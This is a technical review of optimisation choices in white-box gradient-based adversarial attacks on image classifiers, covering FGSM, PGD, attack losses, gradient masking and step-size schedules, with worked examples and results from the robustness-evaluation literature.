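# Optimisation choices in white-box gradient-based adversarial attacks

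## White-box attacks as an optimisation problem

A white-box gradient-based adversarial attack searches for inputs on which a machine-learning model errs. The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights (the numbers set by training), and can therefore compute derivatives through the model. The attacker starts from an ordinary input, usually an image that the model classifies correctly, and uses those derivatives to alter it until the model's answer is wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Biggio and colleagues described such inputs in 2013, and most later work has treated the search for them as a numerical optimisation problem. As in other such problems, the search can end at a poor solution, and where it ends depends on factors such as the step size, the starting point and the function being minimised.

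### What access to the weights gives

Training a neural network involves differentiating a loss with respect to the weights while the data stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes the gradient in both cases. For an image, the input gradient has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

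An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the scores has to estimate the same gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this takes 120,001 queries for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels. They also doubt that white-box attacks on digital images are a realistic threat, since an intruder with access to both the weights and the data stream could overwrite the prediction instead.

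That objection is weaker when the attacker is testing the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the converse does not hold.

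### The problem and its three allowed sets

The attacker's real question, whether the model errs, has a yes-or-no answer, and a yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient. The attacker therefore minimises a differentiable stand-in, the attack loss $J$:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} J(x+\delta)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $\delta$ the change to it and $S$ the set of changes allowed. In a targeted attack, which aims at one particular wrong class, $J$ can be the cross-entropy for that class, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do, and $J$ can be minus the cross-entropy for the correct class. Many papers instead maximise a loss $L$. The two forms are equivalent, and here the attacker always minimises, with $J = -L$ wherever a paper maximises. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)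 states the targeted problem in the minimising form too.

What $S$ contains depends on the object the attacker is building.

For small perturbations, $S$ contains every $\delta$ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most a budget $\epsilon$ and which keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Under the maximum norm, all values may change at once, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The Euclidean norm limits the combined length of the change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. Two common settings are $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Carlini and colleagues concede that a norm limit matches real attackers badly. They defend it as a well-defined test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

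An adversarial patch has no such limit on how far a pixel may move. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes a binary mask that fixes the patch's area and position. With $m$ for the mask (1 inside the patch, 0 outside), $p$ for the patch and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

and the only limit on $p$ is the ordinary range of pixel values. The difficulty comes from elsewhere. Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted one patch to work in many scenes, so they optimised it over random images, positions, rotations and scales, an average that *Filtered-ViT* (2025) writes out as a single expectation.

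A trigger is a short sequence of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. If the vocabulary $V$ has 50,000 tokens and the trigger has five places, $S$ is the set of all $50{,}000^5$ sequences, about $3 \times 10^{23}$. A token can only be replaced by another token, not adjusted slightly like the brightness of an image, so the attacker cannot follow the gradient directly and has to use it as a guide to which substitutions to try.

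### The fast gradient sign method

Early attackers solved the problem for images with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, at considerable cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which is the exact solution when the loss is linear. Write $g$ for the gradient of $J$ at $x$. To first order,

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

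Under the maximum norm each $\delta_i$ has its own limit, $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, so the attacker can make each term of the sum as small as possible without regard to the rest. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $-\epsilon$; if it is negative, $+\epsilon$. Hence

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the predicted fall in $J$ is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. A pixel with a slight effect on the loss moves just as far as one with a strong effect, because under this norm moving it costs nothing. Under a Euclidean limit the same argument gives a step along $-g$ itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$.

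The formula also explains how an invisible change can do so much damage. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any one of them stays at $\epsilon$. With 3,072 inputs (the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image), an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the output moves by about 3, although no input moves by more than 0.01. Random noise with zero mean has no effect on the output on average.

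Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the step is optimal, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$. With the same $\epsilon$, a deeper network classifying all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. The researchers took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. However, a deep network is only roughly linear, and the linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

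### Projected gradient descent

The obvious fix is to take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this procedure, called projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. If $z_k$ is the altered image after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size, the loop under a maximum-norm limit runs as follows.

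1. Start at $z_0$, either the original image $x$ or a random point of the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of $J$ at $z_k$.
3. Take a step downhill: $u = z_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
4. Project, which means replacing $u$ with the nearest allowed point. Here it is enough to clip each value to the interval from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and then to the interval from 0 to 1. The result is $z_{k+1}$.
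5. If the model errs on $z_{k+1}$, stop. Otherwise return to line 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.
6. If there is computing time left, begin again from a new random point.

FGSM is this loop run for one step, with $z_0 = x$ and $\alpha = \epsilon$. For a Euclidean limit, line 4 shrinks any change longer than $\epsilon$ back to length $\epsilon$. In both cases the projection has a closed form and takes almost no compute compared with the gradient.

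A two-pixel image is enough to show the loop at work. Let $x = (0.60,\ 0.95)$ and $\epsilon = 0.10$. The first pixel may then range from 0.50 to 0.70, and the second from 0.85 to 1.00, since 1.05 is not a valid pixel value. Take the toy attack loss

$$J(z) = 10\,(z_1 - 0.57)^2 - z_2 ,$$

and suppose that the model errs wherever $J$ is below $-0.98$. At the start $J = -0.941$. The gradient is $(20(z_1 - 0.57),\ -1)$, which at $x$ equals $(0.6,\ -1)$, so the first pixel should go down and the second up.

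A PGD step with $\alpha = 0.04$ leads to $(0.56,\ 0.99)$. Both values are within their limits, so the projection changes nothing. $J$ is now $0.001 - 0.99 = -0.989$, and the attack has succeeded. FGSM uses the same gradient but moves each pixel by the full 0.10, to $(0.50,\ 1.05)$, which is clipped to $(0.50,\ 1.00)$. $J$ is then $0.049 - 1 = -0.951$, and the model's output is still correct. The FGSM step was in the right direction but too long. It moved the first pixel past its best value, 0.57, which cancelled most of the reduction in $J$ from the second pixel.

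If the attacker continues PGD to lower $J$ further, the next gradient is $(-0.2,\ -1)$ and the step gives $(0.60,\ 1.03)$. This time the projection takes effect and returns the second pixel to 1.00. From then on, the first pixel alternates between 0.56 and 0.60, because a fixed step of 0.04 from either value cannot reach 0.57.

### Measuring success

Two metrics describe the outcome of an attack across a test set. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so inputs it misclassifies without an attack also lower this figure.

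Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attacker finds adversarial versions of 540 of those. The attack success rate is 540 out of 900, or 60%, and robust accuracy is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly. A paper that divided by all 1,000 images and counted every wrong answer as a success would report 64% for the same attack. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if the denominators match. This problem affects robust accuracy less, though robust accuracy also depends on the budget $\epsilon$ and on the search.

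### Why defenders run these attacks

Most researchers who publish on these attacks want to measure a model's weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues give three motives for doing so: to prepare for a real adversary, to learn a system's worst-case behaviour, and to track how far machine perception still falls short of human perception. Random testing is nearly useless for learning worst-case behaviour. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a search directed at failures may find one quickly.

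If an attack fails to find an adversarial example, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) stress in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Mądry and colleagues' tables show the bound falling on a single CIFAR-10 network as the attack improves. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. All three attacks targeted the same weights with the same budget and differed only in how well they searched. The network had been trained on PGD examples, a defence called adversarial training, and its remaining robustness was largely real. Other networks that the group trained on FGSM examples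 with a large $\epsilon$ resisted FGSM but had no robustness against PGD, so testing them with FGSM alone would have wrongly suggested that the defence worked.

Published defence papers often overstated robustness because the attacks they used searched too weakly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a fixed set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on 49 deterministic models from such papers. They counted an input as broken if any of the four attacks broke it. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of the 49 models, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%. These results show how large the error from a weak search can be, but they cover only defences from 2017 to 2020, not current ones.

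### What the loop leaves open

PGD is a template, and whoever runs it has to settle several things that the template does not.

- The loss. Any $J$ that falls as the model comes closer to erring is a candidate, and some have gradients that vanish where the attacker needs them. On the defence that fell to 0%, Croce and Hein's improved PGD left 89.48% of the images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy, and none with a different loss.
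- The starting point, which may be the original image or a random point near it.
- The step size, and whether it stays fixed or shrinks during the run. The two-pixel example stalled on this alone.
- The update rule. The sign of the current gradient is the usual choice, and an attacker may instead use the raw gradient, an average of past gradients, or an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately.
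- The number of restarts.
- The budget of gradient calls, which is the number of steps times the number of restarts. Gowal and colleagues found no clear rule for dividing a limited budget between the two.

In 2019, researchers commonly took these settings from earlier papers. The most popular combination was the sign update on cross-entropy, with a fixed step of about a tenth of $\epsilon$. Gowal and colleagues report that it was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the preceding year. Their results on an MNIST network that Mądry's group had put online for others to attack also allow a comparison between better settings and more computation. The network's public leaderboard listed 89.62% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, or 5,000 gradient calls per image. Gowal and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 89.03% by tuning the settings with the same number of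 calls. With up to 1.8 million calls per image, 360 times as many, tuned PGD lowered it to 88.21%.

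## Why a gradient attack stalls

A PGD run has stalled when the attack loss $J$ stops falling while the model still classifies the input correctly. Papers often attribute this to a local minimum, but a stall has at least four other possible causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The examples below use functions of one variable, which are enough to distinguish the causes. The variable $t$ is the change to a single input value in units of the budget, so it runs from $-1$ to $1$, with the original input at $t = 0$. Unless stated otherwise, the model misclassifies the input where $J$ is negative.

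### Five causes in one dimension

At a true local minimum, no small allowed change lowers $J$, though a larger one may. The function $J(t) = (4t^2-1)^2 - 0.4t$ has one valley near $t = 0.51$, where $J$ is about $-0.20$ and the model errs, and a second near $t = -0.49$, where $J$ is about $0.20$ and the model is still right. A run with short steps ends in the second valley if it starts to the left of about $-0.03$, as almost half of all random starts do. When a run is stuck at such a minimum, the gradient has typically shrunk to zero, any small change to the input raises $J$, and runs from other starts end at different losses. Shorter steps do not help, but a new random start may, as may a step long enough to cross the ridge between the valleys.

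The budget can also create a minimum where the slope is not zero. With $J(t) = 0.5 - 0.3t$, the run ends at $t = 1$ because the projection undoes every further step. The attacker should therefore check whether a step followed by projection still moves the input, not whether the gradient is zero. In this example, no adversarial input exists within the budget, so changing the search would not help.

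A saddle point is also flat, but $J$ decreases in some direction from it. A saddle needs at least two variables. On $J(u,v) = u^2 - v^2$, a run that starts with $v = 0$ moves to the origin and stays there, although any change in $v$ would lower $J$. The closest one-dimensional equivalent is an inflection point, such as $t = 0$ on $J(t) = 0.1 - t^3$. If the attacker multiplies the raw gradient by a step size of 0.1, a run from $t = -0.45$ is still at about $-0.03$ after 100 steps, because the steps shrink with the slope. The sign update with the same step size passes zero on the fifth step and reaches the region of error on the tenth. An attacker can recognise a saddle when the gradient is tiny but a random nudge lowers $J$. Noise, momentum or an update that ignores the gradient's magnitude can get the run moving again.

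In a flat region, the gradient is negligible over a wide range. An example is $J(t) = -\log(1+e^{150t-120})$, where the model is wrong when $t$ is above 0.8. At $t = 0$ the slope has magnitude of about $10^{-50}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and small changes in $t$ leave $J$ unchanged as well. Exact zeros in the gradient at the first step are a sign of a flat region. The remedy is to change the loss or rescale the model's outputs.

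Oscillation comes from a step that is too long, as in the two-pixel example earlier. Let $J(t) = |t-0.55| - 0.02$, so that the model errs only between 0.53 and 0.57. Starting from 0, the sign update with a step of 0.1 reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 forever. Successive gradients then point in opposite directions and $J$ repeats the same few values. A step of 0.05 lands on 0.55, inside the interval where the model errs. If the update uses raw gradients with step size $\alpha$, each step near a minimum with second derivative $c$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\alpha c$, so the attack converges only if $\alpha$ is below $2/c$. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, halves its step when progress stops, partly to break such cycles.

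Gradient masking is a property of the model in which adversarial inputs exist but the gradients do not lead to them. It can produce any of the other symptoms. Suppose the model rounds $t$ to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classifying it, and $J = 0.5 - r(t)$, where $r(t)$ is the rounded value. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so PGD never leaves its starting point. However, the model errs for every $t$ above 0.5, and a quarter of random guesses succeed. A crude search that works where a gradient search fails is the telltale sign of masking. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing $J$ but leave it out when computing the gradient, as if $r(t) = t$. The slope is then $-1$, which points in the right direction.

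### Restarts that end at similar losses

Poor local optima are probably not the usual reason a gradient attack stalls, since they would make runs from different starting points end at very different losses. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with and without adversarial training. For each of a handful of test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set and ran it until the cross-entropy levelled off. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers.

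The runs ended at points about as far apart as two random points of the allowed set, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, $J$ rose towards the middle but stayed well below its value at a random point. $J$ therefore appears to have many separate minima of about equal depth. From this the group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better minima than PGD does.

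The experiment does not rule out isolated deeper minima, as Mądry and colleagues concede; the 100,000 starts show only that such minima are hard to find. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence when all the runs share a defect. In the flat example above, more than half of all random starts stay put with $J$ equal to zero within rounding, so those runs agree perfectly but all fail. Finally, the values that clustered were cross-entropy losses, which are only a stand-in for error. Later experiments found that runs reaching equal cross-entropy can still miss errors that another loss would expose.

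### Gradient masking in published defences

In defence papers, masking has been a more serious problem than poor minima. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for a kind of masking that defeats iterative attacks, distinguished three types and developed an attack technique against each. It examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as secure against white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the conditions set in each defence paper.

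Adding random noise inside the network is a common way to obfuscate gradients. The gradient then differs from one forward pass to the next, so a single sample may be a poor guide to the direction in which $J$ falls on average. An attacker can average the gradients of many passes before each step, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of passes.

Testers usually look for gradient masking by comparing attacks. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail strongly indicate masking, because an attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who does not. High white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy suggests a mixture of masking and real robustness. Athalye and colleagues had already described characteristic signs that a defence obfuscates gradients, and many later defence papers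 treat the absence of five of these signs as proof that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the five signs miss some cases of obfuscation. Any of the signs is therefore a reason to distrust a result, but their absence does not establish robustness. The objection matters most for defences based on noise, whose apparent robustness often comes mainly from obfuscation.

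### How cross-entropy creates a plateau

A stall can also come from the attacker's own choice of loss. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an untargeted attack with correct class $y$, minus the cross-entropy is

$$J = \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_y$ is $1-p_y$, and with respect to any other logit $z_i$ it is $-p_i$. By the chain rule,

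$$\nabla_x J = (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y - \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so this factor can come out in front:

$$\nabla_x J = (1-p_y)\Big(\nabla_x z_y - \sum_{i \ne y} q_i\, \nabla_x z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}.$$

The term in brackets gives the useful direction, which lowers the correct logit and raises a weighted average of the other logits. The factor in front of the brackets goes to zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches one.

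A tiny gradient harms the sign update because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, the update would move just as far on a gradient of $10^{-30}$ as on a gradient of 1. Take three logits of 10, 2 and 1, the first for the correct class. The factor $1-p_y$ is about 0.00046, which is harmless. With all logits ten times as large, it is about $2\times10^{-35}$. Single precision then rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, so the term that lowers the correct logit disappears and only the tiny terms for the other classes remain. With logits twenty times their original size, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient and its sign are exactly zero.

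Multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change their order, so all three versions of this classifier give the same answer on every input. They therefore have the same adversarial inputs and the same true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, at $\epsilon = 0.031$. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more successful. Since the set of adversarial inputs had not changed, the whole difference in measured robustness was search error.

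### Margin and logit-ratio losses

The margin loss, also called the Carlini–Wagner or CW loss, avoids probabilities altogether:

$$J_{\text{margin}} = z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i .$$

The margin loss is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is negative exactly when the model errs, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded, which the sign of cross-entropy does not. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no factor that vanishes as confidence grows. Adding a constant to all logits leaves the loss unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant scales the loss and its gradient by the same constant. Croce and Hein therefore note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause gradient masking.

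They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, to remove this dependence. With $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ for the three largest logits,

$$J_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

The loss doesn't change if the same constant is added to every logit, which cancels in both differences, or if every logit is multiplied by the same positive factor, which cancels in the ratio. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give $(10-2)/(10-1) = 8/9$, and logits of 100, 20 and 10 give the same value. The loss lies between 0 and 1 as long as the model is right. One weakness is that it needs at least three classes. Another is that an attacker can lower it without coming closer to an error. If the third logit in the first example falls from 1 to $-6$, the loss drops from 0.89 to 0.50 although the gap between the top two is still 8.

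On 43 models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks, Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$ left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR were nearly equal on average, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. On models trained for Euclidean robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

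The margin loss can fail because it accounts for only the leading rival. Suppose the correct logit is fixed at 1, rival A's logit is $0.6 + 0.3t$ and rival B's is $0.5 - 0.8t$. A leads at $t = 0$, so following the margin loss increases $t$, and the run ends at $t = 1$ with A at 0.9 and the model still correct. B would have won for any $t$ below $-0.625$. Cross-entropy accounts for both rivals. B's logit changes much faster than A's and its probability is nearly as high, so following cross-entropy decreases $t$ and the attack succeeds. If all the logits were twenty times as large, A's share of the weights $q_i$ would dominate, and following cross-entropy would also increase $t$ and fail.

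*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a more recent loss, the margin between probabilities, $p_y - \max_{i\ne y} p_i$. The paper tests it with 100 steps of PGD on 29 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On every model, the probability margin gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR, and the gap to the best of the three was 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points. However, like the gradient of cross-entropy, its gradient goes to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. The comparison does not test that weakness, since cross-entropy worked acceptably on these models.

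### Alternating between losses

A point where one loss is stationary is usually not stationary for another, so an attacker can switch losses partway through a run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) tested this on 25 robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Each run started at the original image and took 100 steps of fixed length $\epsilon/4$, without restarts. The alternating version switched to a different loss after 50 steps and continued from the point it had reached.

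With the same number of gradient calls, cross-entropy followed by DLR beat each loss alone on all 25 models, lowering robust accuracy by 0.54 to 2.91 points relative to the better of the two. The margin loss followed by DLR gained almost nothing, with changes ranging from a reduction of 0.06 points to an increase of 0.04. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two formulas. A second loss therefore helps if its failures differ from those of the first, and a different formula alone is not enough. In a later comparison by Xie and colleagues, the alternating attack left lower robust accuracy than PGD on the probability margin for 28 of the 29 models.

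These results show that agreement between restarts is limited evidence of a successful attack, because even on adversarially trained networks, where runs using cross-entropy tend to reach similar values, they miss some adversarial inputs. However, the gain of one to three points is small compared with the errors that masking can cause.

The order of the losses can matter. In the example with rivals A and B, a run that begins with cross-entropy moves left, B soon overtakes A, and the margin loss can then complete the attack. A run that begins with the margin loss and reaches $t = 1$ stays there even after switching to cross-entropy, which also favours A at that point. Antoniou and colleagues report a similar case, a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes on which the margin loss gets stuck and cross-entropy succeeds. However, the coefficients they print contradict this result,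 because they put the nearest class boundary 0.50 from the starting point, outside the stated budget of 0.4. The measurements on real models are therefore better evidence.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, report a large gain in measured robustness from changing only how a network is trained. They had the network draw a class at random for each training image, half the time from its own probabilities and half the time uniformly, and rewarded it when the class was correct, instead of minimising cross-entropy. Under a 250-step PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 7, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture trained on cross-entropy. On unaltered images, the two networks scored 88.50% and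 90.74% respectively.

PGD could have failed against the reinforcement-trained network either because fewer adversarial inputs exist within the budget or because it didn't find them. The group's own measurements clearly support the second explanation. Adversarial images made on the conventionally trained network, with the same budget, cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%. Those images were within the budget of the failed PGD run, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 8%.

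Comparing norms gives a tighter lower bound on the share of images for which an attack misses an existing adversarial input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of at most 16/255 in each has a Euclidean length of at most $(16/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 3.48$. A Euclidean budget of 3.5 therefore allows every image that a maximum-norm budget of 16/255 allows. Zou and colleagues measured 4.18% accuracy under PGD with the maximum-norm budget and 65.52% with the Euclidean budget. If both figures belong to the same trained network, the Euclidean attack missed existing adversarial inputs for at least 61% of the test images.

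Other attacks also remove most of the reinforcement-trained network's advantage. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 16.71% for that network and 15.42% for the conventional one. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left 11.96% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues say Square Attack searches within a maximum-norm budget, but they do not state the norm for the Auto-PGD runs. These percentages may therefore not be comparable with those from Euclidean PGD, though the near-tie between the two networks is still informative.

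The group also recorded how the gradient changed during the attack. On the conventional network, the cosine between successive gradients stayed near 0.8, so the steps pointed in similar directions. On the reinforcement-trained network it fell to about $-0.2$, so successive steps partly cancelled. The attack used a fixed step of 0.3. If their directions were unrelated, 250 such steps would typically move the image $0.3\sqrt{250} \approx 4.7$, short of the budget of 7, and opposed steps would move it even less. Zou and colleagues also point to smaller gradients, about 0.1 in length compared with 0.6. These cannot have shortened the steps, because Euclidean PGD rescales each gradient to length 1, but they do mean that each step changes the loss less. Oscillation also produces negative cosines, and because the experiment used a single step size, it cannot show whether the loss surface is unusually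 rough or the step is just too long for it.

The result is different when Zou and colleagues add adversarial training. Under Square Attack, the network with both reinforcement and adversarial training kept 32.41% accuracy, against 19.55% for one with adversarial training alone. Square Attack does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot directly explain this advantage, and part of it may be real. On CIFAR-100, the advantage under Square Attack shrank to about one point (15.14% against 13.95%), and under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy the network with both kinds of training did worse (17.95% against 19.02%). The group did not try attacks designed for reinforcement-trained networks, which might lower these figures further.

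## Step sizes and their schedules

Standard PGD uses one step size for the whole run, so it can stall if the steps are too long to settle at a minimum or too short to reach one. Many later attacks start with long steps and shorten them, either at preset times or when progress slows.

### Steps that are too long

A shorter step reduces the oscillation described earlier. Let $t$ again be the change to one input value in units of $\epsilon$, and let $J(t) = |t - 0.3|$. Sign steps of $\epsilon/4$ starting from $t = 0$ end up alternating between 0.25 and 0.5, the closer of which is 0.05 from the minimum. If the attacker returns to 0.25 and cuts the step to $\epsilon/16$, the next point is 0.3125, only 0.0125 from the minimum. The run then alternates between 0.3125 and 0.25, so getting closer requires a still shorter step.

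With a fixed step $\alpha$, each input value can only reach points spaced $\alpha$ apart, and the nearest may be up to $\alpha/2$ from the minimum. The result is worse when many input values change at once. Suppose $J = \sum_i (t_i - m_i)^2$, with the minima $m_i$ scattered at random. Once every input value alternates around its own minimum, the run switches between two points, and at each of them about half of the values are on the farther side. The average squared distance is then $\alpha^2/3$ per value, compared with $\alpha^2/12$ if each value could stop on the nearer side. Halving $\alpha$ divides both figures by four.

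Croce and Hein note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence, even on convex problems. They ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest steps, which did not give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

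### Steps that are too short

A run of $T$ steps of length $\alpha$ can change an input value by at most $T\alpha$, so seven steps of $\epsilon/10$ from the original image can use at most 70% of the budget. In practice the total change is smaller, because successive gradients do not always point in the same direction.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how attack success depends on the number of input dimensions the attacker may change. They found that with some standard step sizes, their perturbations did not reach size $\epsilon$, so the effective budget was well below the stated one. This would have distorted any comparison between budgets.

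They chose a longer step by treating the run as a random walk, in which $T$ unrelated steps under a Euclidean limit cover a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{T}$. This equals $\epsilon$ when $\alpha = \epsilon/\sqrt{T}$. Godfrey and colleagues doubled this value to be safe, which gives $\epsilon/5$ for 100 steps. For the maximum norm, they required only that the largest of the $d$ changes reach $\epsilon$. With the same doubling, the rule is

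$$\alpha = \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{T}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-1/d)},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/d)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/d$. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, for which this quantity is about 4.36. The step for a 100-step run is then about $\epsilon/22$.

Godfrey and colleagues say that the assumption of unrelated steps is almost certainly false, and they use it only for a rough estimate. The maximum-norm rule is also lenient, because under the same assumption a typical input value would move by about $0.46\epsilon$. Most values would therefore end well inside their limits, even though the largest change reaches the limit. For a typical value to move by $\epsilon$ in 100 steps, each step has to be about $\epsilon/10$.

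### Detecting cycles

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, keep the step size fixed and save computation by stopping a run when it starts to repeat itself. In PGD with a fixed step and no momentum, each point fully determines the next, provided the model has no random component. A run that returns to an earlier point will therefore follow the same path again. The model classified every point on that path correctly the first time, so continuing cannot produce an error. The method stores a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of each perturbation and stops when one recurs. It also stops as soon as the model errs, a check that Doldo and colleagues found missing from the PGD code of three popular software libraries.

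They tested the method on 12 robust networks from RobustBench, with a step of $\epsilon/4$ and at most 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all 12. Cycle detection cut the number of steps by 42% to 92% on the five ImageNet networks and by 46% to 96% on the three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, it cut steps by about 96% on two networks but by less than 2% on the other two, where most of the failed runs did not repeat a point within 1,000 steps. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network, so nearly all the computation went into images that the attack never broke.

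Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the surface of the allowed set, where at least one input value is at its limit. They suggest that the run is often heading for a minimum outside the budget and that the projection keeps pulling it back. The example with the minimum at 0.3 alternates well inside its interval, but it can be consistent with their observation because, in an image with thousands of input values, some can alternate while others stay at their limits.

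In one of their measurements, on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack cycled between two points and the cosine between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. If a share $f$ of the signs differs between two such vectors, the cosine is $1 - 2f$, so about 15% of the signs were changing. The other 85% of the input values had the same gradient sign at every step but did not move, so the projection must have held them at a limit. A shorter step would therefore have directly affected only about 15% of the values in that run.

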